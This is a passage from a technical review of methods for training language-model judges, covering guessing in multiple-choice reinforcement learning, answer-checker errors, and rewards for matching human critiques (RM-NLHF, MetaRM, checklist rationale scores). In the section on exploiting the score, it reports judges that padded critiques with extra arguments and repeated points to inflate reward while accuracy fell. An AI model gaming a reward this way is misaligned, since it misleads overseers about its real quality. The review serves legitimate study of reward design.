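The size of the advantage is uncertain. Four of the five benchmarks are multiple choice, which favors training in that format. Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison between original and stronger options three times, but the scores they list for the original options nearly match the untrained models' scores in the table above (39.33% for Qwen and 48.59% for Llama). The repeats may therefore show the gain over no training, which is larger than the gain over ordinary multiple-choice training.

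Their measurements of lucky answers are more directly relevant to judges. A language model, with human verification, checked the reasoning in a sample of responses to questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The share of responses that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning was 24.1% with two options and 9.5% with ten. If flawed reasoning led only to random guesses, and was equally common in both formats, the share would have fallen to a fifth, or 4.8%. It probably fell less because a model can rule out some weak options without understanding the question.

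### The difficulty of checking open answers

Without options, a program has to decide whether the model's answer means the same as the reference answer. Akter and colleagues required an exact match. If the reference was "(A) Sky is blue", a model that chose A but worded the rest differently got no reward. To limit such errors, they dropped open-ended questions with answers longer than ten words. They also discarded multiple-choice questions that made no sense without their options. In a separate experiment on mostly multiple-choice data, asking for only the letter instead of the letter and its text raised average accuracy by 1.20 points, about as much as they gained from removing the options in the other experiment.

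More flexible checkers also make mistakes. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each *Big-Math* question four times and examined 226,000 responses that a widely used rule-based checker had marked wrong. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of these (38.5%) were correct, or about 9% of all responses. A manual check of 200 supported the models' judgment in all but one case. The most common causes of the checker's mistakes were ordinary words in an answer, differences in formatting, and differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

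Youden's index (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) can be used to roughly compare these errors with random guessing. If a question has k options and the answer is guessed at random, the index is 1 − 1/k. If the question is open-ended and nobody can guess the answer, the index is 1 minus the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. Removing the options therefore improves the index only if the checker rejects less than 25% of correct answers for a four-option question, or less than 50% for a two-option question.

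A checker can exceed the lower limit. When Xu and colleagues trained models on 5,000 difficult questions, about 20% of all rollouts were correct answers marked wrong. The checker was therefore rejecting over a quarter of the correct rollouts, unless at least 80% of all rollouts were correct, which is unlikely on difficult questions. Early in training, it found no correct rollout for 50% of the questions, while the language models found none for 35%, so many questions that could have been useful for training gave no signal. These figures are probably higher than usual, because choosing questions with low measured success rates also selects those whose answers the checker misreads. Rejecting correct answers may also do less harm than rewarding wrong ones, as it did in Rad and colleagues' experiment.

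The usual solution is to have a language model check the answers. Xu and colleagues trained a small model to re-examine answers that rule-based checks reject, which raised accuracy by up to 10% on a benchmark of hard-to-check answers. Kimi Team trained a reward model to decide whether a free-form answer matches the reference. These checkers also make right-or-wrong judgments, but having a reference answer makes their task much easier.

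### Why judges cannot simply drop the options

Wang and colleagues argue that neither remedy is available for judges, because pairwise comparison "cannot be abandoned or restructured". A mathematics question can be asked without its options, since the sum of the prime factors of 2010 is the same either way, but a pairwise judge has nothing to compare without the two answers. Kimi k1.5's guessing test would remove 99.6% of a pairwise dataset if the judge guessed at random.

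*Big-Math* includes a question with the same problem. It gives two different positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, and defines y₁ and y₂ as weighted averages of them, using a number a between 0 and 1. The solver has to say whether x₁x₂ is greater than, equal to or less than y₁y₂. The answer to Llama's rewritten version was still one of three symbols, so the rewrite failed the third step.

A better rewriting was possible, however. The question could have asked for the difference between the products:

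y₁y₂ − x₁x₂ = a(x₁ − x₂)² / (1 + a)²

This is always positive, so y₁y₂ is greater, and a solver is very unlikely to guess the formula. A comparison can therefore become an open-ended question when it depends on a definite quantity. People may agree on which of two letters of condolence is better, but there is no formula for how much better it is.

Some developers choose the two-way format so that the model can learn from a reward that a program can check. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) describes how to turn tasks with no single correct answer into a choice between a better and a worse response, in random order. This makes the reward checkable, but it also makes the answer easy to guess.

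The format is fixed only in pairwise comparison, where the judge must choose between two answers. Judges can also give scores, rank several answers or locate an error. When a judge marks a single solution right or wrong, the trainer can ask for more than the verdict.

Even in pairwise training, developers can choose which answers to compare. Guo and colleagues cut MMLU-Pro questions down to two options and varied the wrong one, then tested the trained models on questions with ten options. With a randomly chosen wrong option, Llama scored 52.44% and Qwen 46.66%. With the option that had fooled the model least often, the scores were lower, at 49.36% and 39.87%, and the models learned to give shorter responses. With the option that had fooled the model most often, the scores were only slightly higher than with a random one, at 53.22% and 46.98%. For judges, this suggests avoiding pairs in which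 one answer is obviously bad. But people are more likely to disagree about closely matched answers, which makes the labels less reliable, unless one answer is demonstrably wrong.

Tests in the same two-way format may not reveal what a judge has failed to learn. In another of Guo and colleagues' experiments, training Qwen2.5-14B on two-option questions raised its accuracy on such questions from 81.88% to 86.13%, but its accuracy on ten-option questions rose only from 62.63% to 62.92%. Training on ten-option questions instead raised these scores to 83.79% and 67.94%, respectively. Two-option training may have helped so little on ten-option questions partly because models trained this way tend to keep choosing A or B. The result is also consistent with the model getting better at choosing between two options without getting much better at solving the problem.

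## Rewarding a judge for critiques that match a human's

A pairwise judge has to choose between two answers, so Wang and colleagues at Alibaba keep the two-way verdict but also reward the critique. In their method, RM-NLHF (reward modeling from natural language human feedback), a judge that reaches the right verdict gets a bonus if its critique gives the same main reasons as a person who compared the same answers.

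One of their examples shows what the bonus is for. A user asks about the main causes of the French Revolution. Answer A names economic crisis, social inequality, Enlightenment ideas and the cost of France's part in the American Revolution. Answer B blames the revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weak leadership. The judge writes that both answers are factually correct and picks A because it lists several connected causes. The human also prefers A, but because B gets the history wrong. The judge missed that error, but an outcome reward would still give it full marks for picking the same answer as the human.

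### Human feedback in writing

The human critiques for RM-NLHF come from HelpSteer3, a dataset from NVIDIA. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 pairs of answers that 17 language models wrote in response to real users' requests. Just under half of the requests are general. The rest are about programming or science and engineering, or are in one of 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 annotators took part, and those who judged code needed work experience in software engineering.

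Three to five annotators judged each pair independently. They chose one of six ratings, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", or said that neither response was valid. They also justified the choice in one or two sentences of 10 to 50 words. They could search the web but not use a language model.

The NVIDIA team then kept the three ratings that agreed most closely, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. The remaining ratings agree closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement), partly because the filtering removed ratings that disagreed. The kappa also doesn't measure whether the justifications agree, since two annotators can both prefer answer A for different reasons.

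### Scoring a critique against a human's

To use a written justification as a reward, the trainer has to turn it into a number. In RM-NLHF, a separate language model, GPT-5 mini, compares the judge's critique with the human's in five steps:

1. It checks whether the judge makes the same point several times. If so, the score is 0.
2. It extracts the human's key arguments, meaning reasons strong enough to justify the choice by themselves. If the human identifies a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake, only that argument counts.
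3. It extracts the judge's key arguments in the same way.
4. It counts the matches. A matching argument has to make the same point, for or against the same answer, and each of the judge's arguments can match only once.
5. It calculates the F1 score.

F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's arguments that match, with recall, the share of the human's arguments that the judge found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × matches / (human's arguments + judge's arguments)

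Suppose the human gives two key arguments and the judge gives three. If one matches, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 2/5 = 0.4. If two match, F1 is 4/5 = 0.8. A critique passes if its score is above 0.5, so only the second would pass.

Wang and colleagues chose this score after testing several automatic methods on 49 examples from HelpSteer3. They marked the judge's critique in each example as correct or incorrect by hand, then measured how often each method agreed with their labels. In one method, a language model checks directly whether the critique is accurate. The others compare it with the human's critique, using either all the arguments or only the key ones.

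| Scoring model | Asked directly | F1 on all arguments | F1 on key arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5% | 85.7% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.0% | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% |

Having a human critique to compare with made the task much easier, just as a reference answer makes an open-ended mathematics answer easier to check. Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5 mini and key arguments because Gemini costs more than seven times as much. With only 49 examples, GPT-5 mini's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%.

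GPT-4o mini's 26.5% is far worse than coin-flipping. Most likely, it approved almost every critique and only about 13 of the 49 were correct. If so, rejecting every critique would have scored 73.5%, and GPT-5 mini beat that by six examples. The test gives good reason not to ask a model directly, but it is weak evidence that the F1 score reliably separates good critiques from bad ones.

### Correct verdicts with flawed critiques

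Wang and colleagues used the same kind of score, with Gemini 2.5 Pro comparing the critiques, to measure how often existing judges reach the right verdict with a flawed critique. The table combines those results with the judges' accuracy on the same part of HelpSteer3. The last column assumes that every wrong verdict came with a flawed critique, which Wang and colleagues found was almost always true.

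| Judge | Verdicts that are correct | Correct verdicts with a flawed critique | Chance of a correct verdict when the critique is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 26.1% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 33.6% | 58% |
| RM-R1 (7 billion parameters) | 65.0% | 44.2% | 45% |

For Gemini, 21.4% of all verdicts were right but had a flawed critique and 17.9% were wrong, so a flawed critique led to the right verdict about 54% of the time. The rates for all three judges are close to the guessing model's 50%, so their verdicts are little better than chance when they miss the human's reasons.

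In mathematics, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found very few solutions on MATH-500 that reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. They attribute the difference to the size of the solution space.

The two checks, however, measured different things. For mathematics, Gemini compared each solution with a reference solution and judged whether its reasoning was valid, so a sound solution could pass even if it took another route. A judge's critique had to match the human's arguments and would fail if it relied on others, even sound ones. In the French Revolution example, answer A does cover more causes than B, which is a fair reason to prefer it, but the judge would get no credit for saying so.

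A critique can fail even if it contains the human's argument. If the human gives one key argument and the judge gives that argument plus two other decisive ones, F1 is 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.5, which is just too low to pass. An annotator limited to 50 words will often leave out good arguments, so thorough judges are at a disadvantage.

The last column of the table gives some indirect evidence that few of the "flawed" critiques were in fact valid. A judge with valid reasons should usually choose the right answer, so if many of these critiques were valid, their verdicts should be right much more than half the time, but the rate is near 50%. A mixture of valid critiques and badly misleading ones could also give that rate, so people would have to assess the critiques directly to settle the matter.

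The finding that wrong verdicts almost always come with flawed critiques is less informative than it seems, because the scoring method nearly guarantees it. If a human prefers A and the judge prefers B, the judge will mostly argue for B, and those arguments cannot match the human's arguments for A. Gemini also scored its own critiques, which may have inflated the scores.

The problem does not depend on this score, since Guo and colleagues also found lucky answers to two-option exam questions when they had a model check the reasoning directly.

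### Adding the critique to the reward

The RM-NLHF reward has three cases:

- −1 if the judge's output does not follow the required format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 + λ × R_process if the verdict is right

R_process is 1 if the critique passes the F1 test and 0 if it fails. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the critique counts.

The four rollouts from the earlier GRPO example show the effect. Suppose the human's key argument is about the error in answer B, and λ is 0.5.

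| Rollout | Critique | Verdict | Advantage with outcome reward | New reward | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Finds the error in B | Right | +0.58 | 1.5 | +0.82 |
| 3 | Prefers A for its length | Right | +0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Prefers B for its tone | Wrong | −1.73 | 0 | −1.63 |

The average reward is now 1, the same as rollout 3's reward, so training no longer reinforces its lucky verdict. With λ = 1, rollout 3's advantage would be −0.30, and training would discourage that verdict.

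The bonus would also help in the guessing model with 40% sound rollouts. Without it, the gap in advantage between sound reasoning and guessing is just over half as large as it would be with a thousand possible answers. A perfect critique score with λ = 0.5 would raise that to nearly four-fifths.

The critique has the most influence on questions that the judge always gets right, from which it learns nothing under an outcome reward. With the bonus, if all four verdicts in a group are right and two of the critiques pass, those two get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1. These values are the same for any λ above zero because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The critique score therefore determines the whole update on these questions, so any scoring mistakes by GPT-5 mini affect it.

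Wang and colleagues first tried the reward on HelpSteer3 alone, where every pair has a human critique. They trained two small reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, for 150 steps. From about step 70 until the end of training, both gave more accurate verdicts than versions trained with the outcome reward.

### Predicting the score where no human critique exists

The full training set for RM-NLHF has 164,062 pairs, but only the 36,255 from HelpSteer3 come with human critiques. For the others, Wang and colleagues use a second reward model, MetaRM, to predict the reward the judge's critique would have earned. MetaRM starts as a copy of the judge, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It takes the question, the two answers and the critique as input, and predicts a total reward between 0 and 1 + λ.

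Before reinforcement learning begins, the untrained judge writes eight judgments for each HelpSteer3 question, and MetaRM learns to predict their rewards. Each step of the main training then works as follows:

1. The judge writes rollouts for questions with and without human critiques.
2. GPT-5 mini scores the critiques that it can compare with a human's.
3. The trainer updates MetaRM on those scores.
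4. The updated MetaRM scores the remaining critiques.
5. The trainer updates the judge on all the rollouts.

On a pair without a human critique, a wrong verdict still earns a reward of 0. A right verdict earns either 1 or MetaRM's prediction, whichever is larger.

Because MetaRM predicts the total reward without seeing the label, this rule tends to give good critiques too little reward when the verdict is uncertain. Suppose λ is 0.5, and MetaRM gives the verdict an 80% chance of being right and the critique a 50% chance of passing if it is. The expected reward is 0.8 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1, so the judge gets no bonus.

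To test MetaRM, Wang and colleagues split HelpSteer3 in two and withheld the human critiques for one half. They compared several rewards for that half and always used the human critiques for the other. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Reward for pairs without human critiques | Qwen-based model (7B) | Llama-based model (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| No training at all | 52.1% | 57.6% |
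| Outcome reward | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| MetaRM, trained once at the start | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| MetaRM, updated at every step | 55.5% | 63.6% |
| Updated MetaRM, ignoring the label | 55.8% | 61.4% |

Updating MetaRM throughout training helps because the judge's writing changes. The version trained only at the start became less accurate at scoring critiques as training went on. Updating it too aggressively cut the Qwen-based model's average to 54.1%. Ignoring the label was slightly better for one model, but the other model's accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 was 35.6%, compared with 52.0% when the label counted.

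The second row of the table shows a simple mixture, with human critiques for half the pairs and outcome rewards for the rest. Wang and colleagues call this mixture "catastrophic". They report that it did worse than using outcome rewards for everything, and suggest that the two kinds of reward conflict. "Catastrophic" seems too strong, since both models still improved on their untrained versions. The explanation is also incomplete, because GRPO compares rollouts only with others for the same question, so a reward of 1.5 on one question is never compared directly with a reward of 1 on another.

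A later experiment did not show the same harm. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, scored critiques by a different method, and in one experiment they scored only the 20% of pairs that had human critiques. One model averaged 67.2% accuracy, compared with 65.9% when trained on outcome rewards alone. A second model scored 67.4% either way. Their method also used the human critiques to guide second attempts at failed questions, which may have offset some harm from the mixture.

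### How judges exploited the score

A judge can also exploit a score for critiques. Wang and colleagues first used recall, the fraction of the human's arguments that the judge finds. The judge learned to list more and more arguments, so its training reward rose while its accuracy on benchmarks fell. If the human gives three arguments and the judge lists twelve that include all three, recall is 100%, but precision is 25% and F1 is 0.4.

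The test on 49 examples did not reveal this problem. For all three scoring models, recall on key arguments agreed with the human marks exactly as often as F1 did. But the critiques in that test came from a judge that had never been rewarded for raising its recall.

F1 worked for longer, but late in extended training runs the judge learned to repeat the same critique. Its outputs became extremely long, and its critique reward rose while its verdicts became less accurate. An exact count would give no credit for repetition, so the judge was presumably exploiting mistakes by GPT-5 mini or MetaRM. Limiting the bonus to correct verdicts did not prevent this.

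Wang and colleagues responded by adding the check for repeated points that now comes first in the scoring prompt. It deals with the trick they had noticed, but a judge might still find others, such as rewording the same argument several times.

### How much accuracy improves

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen-based model on all 164,062 pairs for 1,200 steps, then repeated the training with parts of the method changed. The average they report for the full method does not match the seven benchmark scores beside it, and the May 2026 revision still contains the error. The last column gives the average calculated from those scores.

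| Training method | Printed average | Recalculated average |
|---|---|---|
| Full RM-NLHF | 64.8% | 63.4% |
| No critique reward | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Critique reward for wrong verdicts too | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| MetaRM also trained on pairs without human critiques | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The critique reward therefore adds about 1.9 points, not 3.2. It raised accuracy on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.2 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

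The correction changes the other two comparisons more. Restricting the bonus to right verdicts adds 0.6 points instead of 2.0, and scores on two of the benchmarks were higher without the restriction. The restriction may matter more in longer runs, because without it the similarity to human critiques stopped improving late in training and even declined.

Training MetaRM only on HelpSteer3 adds 0.1 points instead of 1.5, compared with a version that also learned from the other datasets using only whether the verdict was right. Wang and colleagues take the difference as evidence that HelpSteer3's critiques transfer well to other kinds of question, but the two versions are practically equal. The full method also beat outcome rewards on benchmarks unrelated to HelpSteer3, which is stronger evidence for transfer.

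RM-NLHF also beat two earlier judges built on the same base model, RM-R1 at 57.6% and the *Reward Reasoning Model* judge at 59.0%. But most of that lead came from something other than the critique reward, probably differences in training data. Wang and colleagues' own judge scored 61.6% without that reward, which accounts for 4.0 of the 5.8 points over RM-R1.

At 32 billion parameters, RM-NLHF scored 73.0% and RM-R1 scored 70.4%, but there was no matching outcome-only judge for comparison, so the critiques' contribution is unknown. An ordinary single-score reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 68.7%, well above the smaller RM-NLHF judge.

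The extra accuracy requires moderately more training time. Each training step took 196 seconds instead of 156 for the smaller judge (26% more) and 766 seconds instead of 655 for the larger one (17% more). These times apply when GPT-5 mini scores critiques while the judge is still writing others. When the scoring waited until the judge had finished writing, a step took 289 seconds for the smaller judge and 874 for the larger one. The trainer also has to pay for GPT-5 mini, and somebody has to write the human critiques.

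### Better policies and better feedback

A judge's accuracy matters mainly because the judge can be used to improve other models. Wang and colleagues trained a policy for 100 steps on HelpSteer3 questions with the smaller RM-NLHF judge, and trained another from the same starting model with a judge that had been trained without the critique reward. Each judge ranked its policy's answers in a tournament that eliminated an answer after two losses. Four other language models then compared the two policies on Arena-Hard-V2.0, a set of difficult user requests.

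On average, the policy trained with RM-NLHF won 52.3% of the comparisons and lost 39.4%, with the rest tied. It also wrote shorter answers, so language models' preference for long answers cannot explain the result. The lead depended heavily on which model compared the answers. It was 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro and 17 with GPT-5.1, but less than 6 with Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.5.

The judges also differed when picking the best of eight answers. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems, the policy by itself solved 77.1%. Letting RM-NLHF choose among eight attempts raised this to 86.0%, while the outcome-only judge lowered it to 75.0%, worse than picking an attempt at random. The difference was much smaller on MATH-500, where RM-NLHF reached 67.6% and the outcome-only judge 66.0%.

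These results don't show whether the critiques themselves were better, because a policy or a user may need only the verdict. To test the critiques, Wang and colleagues had the RM-NLHF judge pick the two best answers to each question, then had both it and the outcome-only judge critique that pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote a new answer, with instructions to change only what the critique called for. With critiques from RM-NLHF, 87.2% of the programs were correct, compared with 82.3% for the outcome-only judge, a difference of eight problems. On MATH-500, the scores were 68.4% and 67.0%. The differences are modest, but they are the clearest evidence that the method improved the critiques, since the rest of the procedure was the same for both judges.

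The other evidence about critique quality is harder to interpret. On HelpSteer3, RM-NLHF used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, while the outcome-only judge used 1,633. RM-NLHF also used "unusable" and "incorrect" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. It may have found more real faults, but a judge trained to match the annotators' arguments might also copy their bluntness.

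Wang and colleagues also report that fewer of the judge's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. They measured this by how similar the critiques were to human ones, which is what the training rewarded, so an improvement was to be expected.

### A second group's results

Li and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and Tencent, reran RM-NLHF to compare it with their own method. They used two different base models and 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of them with human critiques. With Qwen3-4B, the gain over outcome rewards alone almost vanished, with RM-NLHF averaging 66.25% over seven benchmarks and outcome rewards 65.93%. With Gemma3-12B, RM-NLHF did slightly worse than outcome rewards alone, averaging 67.21% compared with 67.44%.

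The advantage in training policies was also small. Li and colleagues used the Gemma judges to train a policy for 100 steps on HelpSteer3 questions, much as Wang and colleagues had done.

| Benchmark for the trained policy | Outcome-only judge | RM-NLHF judge |
|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83.7% | 84.1% |
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2) | 40.5% | 40.4% |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard-V2.0) | 19.2% | 19.7% |

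These tests did not compare the two policies' answers directly, so their results are not on the same scale as the earlier 52.3% and 39.4%. Still, a large advantage should have shown up to some extent.

The two groups' experiments differ in ways that could explain their different results. Li and colleagues had a third as many human critiques and trained small sets of added weights instead of the whole model. Developers also have less incentive to optimize a rival method than their own. The length of training is a less likely explanation, since Wang and colleagues saw a benefit on HelpSteer3 after about 18,000 questions, though all of those had a human critique. Together, the results suggest that rewarding similarity to human critiques raises the accuracy of verdicts by between zero and two points.

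Li and colleagues think RM-NLHF wastes much of what the annotators wrote. It reduces each human critique to one number, so the judge learns whether its own critique passed, but not which argument it missed or got wrong.

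## Breaking human reasons into items a judge must find

One way to use more of what annotators write is to keep their reasons separate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen group, tried this in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a month after RM-NLHF appeared. They break people's comments into a checklist, then reward the judge for how much of the list it finds and how early it mentions each point. The judge still learns from a single number, but one with more possible values than RM-NLHF's pass or fail.

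### From comments to a checklist

The comments come from HelpSteer3, the NVIDIA dataset that RM-NLHF uses. GPT-5 rewrites the annotators' comments on each pair of answers as separate items. Each item must describe a specific fault that the comments support. GPT-5 merges duplicates and drops vague remarks, neutral observations and points that conflict.

In one example, a user insists that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. Comments from three annotators became three items, all about the first answer: it suggests without evidence that Geoffrey Howe called himself "mesmerized", it doesn't directly deny the hypnosis, and it digresses into the difference between metaphors and literal claims. The list omits one annotator's remark that the second answer was "less subjective".

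Wang, Liu and colleagues kept 1,000 pairs for their test set, each with three to seven items (4.37 on average). They checked 93 lists by hand and found them faithful to the comments.

### Matching the judge's reasons to the list

The judge lists its reasons in order of importance, then gives its verdict. Another language model scores how fully those reasons make each human point, from 0 (missing, contradicted or too vague) to 1 (the same point with the same evidence). Each of the judge's reasons can count toward only one human item, and each item can count only once. Otherwise a judge could write "A ignores the instructions" and claim several items with it. Of all the pairings that this rule allows, the method uses the one with the highest total score:

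rationale consistency = total score of the best pairing / number of human items

The published figures are averages of this measure over all test pairs. Because the measure is a form of recall, longer lists would have an advantage, so every judge must give the same number of reasons in the test, such as five. The team calls the whole procedure MetaJudge.

The main example is a request for short ads for a game called "Tips". The ads should tell people to play in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. Both o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and the smaller o3-mini choose answer B, as the human does.

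| Human's reason | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Found | Missed |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit the ads | Missed | Missed |
| A goes over 100 characters | Found | Missed |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Found | Missed |
| Rationale consistency | 3/4 = 75% | 0/4 = 0% |

The smaller model praised B's emojis, clear labels and "Under 100 Characters" heading. It criticized A for not mentioning a character count, but didn't check the length of either. Three of A's four ads exceed 100 characters, but only if hashtags count. An outcome reward would have given both models the same score.

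Wang, Liu and colleagues call behavior like o3-mini's "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that phrase usually means a model hides its real aims during training. They use it only to mean that a judge gives the right verdict for the wrong reasons, and their experiments don't test for hidden aims.

### Would two people match each other better?

The team tested 19 models released over the previous year. The best scored only about 0.4. Accuracy and consistency generally rose together, but there were exceptions. For example, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its consistency was almost 50% lower.

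The measure is at least stable. Scores barely changed when a different language model did the matching, and the models being scored ranked similarly on 207 creative-writing pairs with new annotators (rank correlation 0.85). But two matching models can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that the matches are right.

Wang, Liu and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that language models can't yet replace human annotators. This conclusion depends on how a second person would score, and studies of other tasks suggest that people often give different reasons from one another.

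Peer review provides a direct comparison. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how often two reviewers of the same paper raised the same points. The overlap was 28.6% for Nature journals and 35.3% for ICLR, a machine learning conference. GPT-4's overlap with a human reviewer was slightly higher, at 30.9% and 39.2%. HelpSteer3 annotators should agree more often, because two short answers give them far less to comment on than a research paper gives its reviewers.

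People can also agree on a label for different reasons. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied explanations of whether one sentence follows from another, sorted into eight broad types. When all four annotators chose the same label, the average overlap in their types of reason was 0.76 in one dataset and 0.62 in another. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) compares critiques of photographs. On two of four measures, some models matched the human critiques better than people matched one another.

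The most relevant evidence comes from *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which extracted 1.2 million short principles, such as "clarity", from comments by HelpSteer3's own annotators. It kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same answer had named a similar one. About 100,000 survived, or 8%. A looser definition of "similar" would have kept about 24%. If each principle had to match two other annotators, and those matches were independent, the chance of matching any one of them would be roughly 30% to 50%. This crude estimate puts 0.4 well within the human range.

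The checklists also combine comments from several people, so someone who contributed two points to an average list would score only 2/4.37 = 0.46.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that good judges do converge on the same reasons. They had Gemini 3 Pro combine the annotators' comments into one reference explanation, then check whether each judge had found the decisive points in it. Only about 12% of the correct verdicts from GPT-5 (in its reasoning mode) and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed this check. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the references and did the checking, which may favor models that reason like it. The two results are compatible, since a judge can find the main reason and miss most of the lesser ones. Researchers could measure how well people do by leaving one annotator's comments out of each checklist and scoring that person like a judge.

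### The reward for finding reasons

In training, Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply two numbers:

reward = average precision × outcome

The outcome is the usual 1 or 0 for the verdict. Average precision comes from research on search engines, where it rewards a system for putting relevant results near the top. Each reason in the judge's list that matches a human item contributes a fraction, which is the share of reasons up to and including it that have matched. Average precision is the sum of these fractions divided by the number of human items.

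Suppose the human gives four reasons and the judge gives five, of which the first and third match the human's. Precision at those two positions is 1/1 and 2/3, so average precision is (1 + 0.667) / 4 = 0.42. If the matches came fourth and fifth instead, it would be (0.25 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.16. F1, which RM-NLHF uses, ignores order, so it would be 0.44 in both cases.

A weakness of average precision is that, unlike F1, it does not fall when a judge adds unmatched reasons to the end of its list. In the earlier example of a judge that lists twelve arguments to cover the human's three, F1 is 0.4, but average precision is 1 if the matching reasons come first and 0.18 if they come last. A judge therefore has to put its best reasons first, but can still gain by adding speculative ones afterwards. The Qwen team did not limit the number of reasons during training, but their test results can't benefit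 from longer lists because the test fixes the length.

Multiplying by the outcome has a larger effect, because a right verdict here earns nothing unless at least one reason matches. In RM-NLHF, a right verdict earns at least 1 even if none of the reasons are sound. The table uses the same four rollouts as before and assumes that the first two each have an average precision of 0.42.

| Rollout | Critique | Verdict | Advantage, outcome only | Advantage, RM-NLHF (λ = 0.5) | Advantage, combined reward |
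|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Finds the error in B | Right | +0.58 | +0.82 | +1 |
| 3 | Prefers A for its length | Right | +0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Prefers B for its tone | Wrong | −1.73 | −1.63 | −1 |

Training now discourages a correct verdict reached by luck as strongly as a wrong one. But a sound reason that the annotators didn't write down also gets no reward. And if none of the rollouts match any item, the question provides no training signal, even when some verdicts are right and others wrong.

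Youden's index gives a rough idea of when the stricter rule is worthwhile. For guesses between two answers, a bare verdict has an index of 0.5. If each critique either passes or fails, and guesses never pass, the stricter rule's index is the share of sound critiques that pass, so it is higher than the bare verdict's when more than half of them do.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding the judge's reasons but not the outcome. The judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons, because the reward did not connect the two.

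Rewarding a judge for agreeing with itself would not be enough either. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and found that judges can give reasons that consistently support a verdict people reject. Asking for reasons also did not reliably make the verdicts more accurate.

### How reasons decay under outcome-only training

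The Qwen team trained judges on HelpSteer3 with the combined reward and compared them with judges trained the same way but with only the outcome reward. The table shows the judges' rationale consistency.

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Outcome only | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Combined reward | 0.372 | 0.253 |

Outcome-only training made the judges' reasons less like people's reasons. The trainers could not have detected this from the outcome reward, which rose almost identically under both methods.

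Training also changed the kinds of reasons given. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, checked each reason for seven flaws, including praising one answer without comparing it with the other. That flaw appeared in 18% of reasons before training, 62% after outcome-only training and 0.05% after training with the combined reward. Outcome-only training also produced more reasons based purely on style.

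Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge stops checking details because easier cues earn nearly the same reward. This would be a worse problem than the one in the toy model of guessing, where training on outcomes still makes sound reasoning more common on average. Their explanation fits cases where a shortcut predicts the label about as well as careful reasoning does.

Some of the measured decay may only be a change in how the judge words its reasons. In one example, two answers describe the moves of a video game character. Before training, the judge got credit for one of the human's three points, that B lacks a section on "Unique Abilities". After outcome-only training it got credit for none, although it correctly noticed two misspellings in B that weren't on the human's list and praised A for including all the required sections. The checklists contain only faults, so a judge that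 switches from criticizing B to praising A can lose credit for the same observation.

Another example gives stronger evidence of the decay. A user asks how to stop a Python conversion tool from adding certain lines to a program. The judge trained on outcomes praises response A for using the tool's actual option, but the human listed that option as wrong.

The gains from the combined reward also call for some caution, because the judge improved on much the same measure it was trained to raise. On creative writing, it ended only 0.014 above the untrained model, so most of what it learned about HelpSteer3's annotators apparently did not carry over to new annotators.

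An independent check by Lai and colleagues found mixed results. They trained judges of two sizes on outcomes alone and measured the share of correct verdicts whose reasons miss the decisive points. On HelpSteer3, that share rose from 40.0% to 46.9% for the judge with 14 billion parameters, but fell slightly for the one with 8 billion, from 45.8% to 44.6%. On two other benchmarks, it rose by about 9 percentage points for the larger judge and by 1 to 2 for the smaller. Outcome-only training can evidently make reasons worse, but not always by much.

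R-Align, their own method, gives a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and the reasons contain the decisive points, and 0 otherwise. It reduced the share of flawed reasons on HelpSteer3 to 29.2% for the larger judge and 34.6% for the smaller. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference explanations in its training data after being shown the correct labels. This makes the method cheaper than one that needs human comments, but the judge learns Gemini's reasons for people's preferences.

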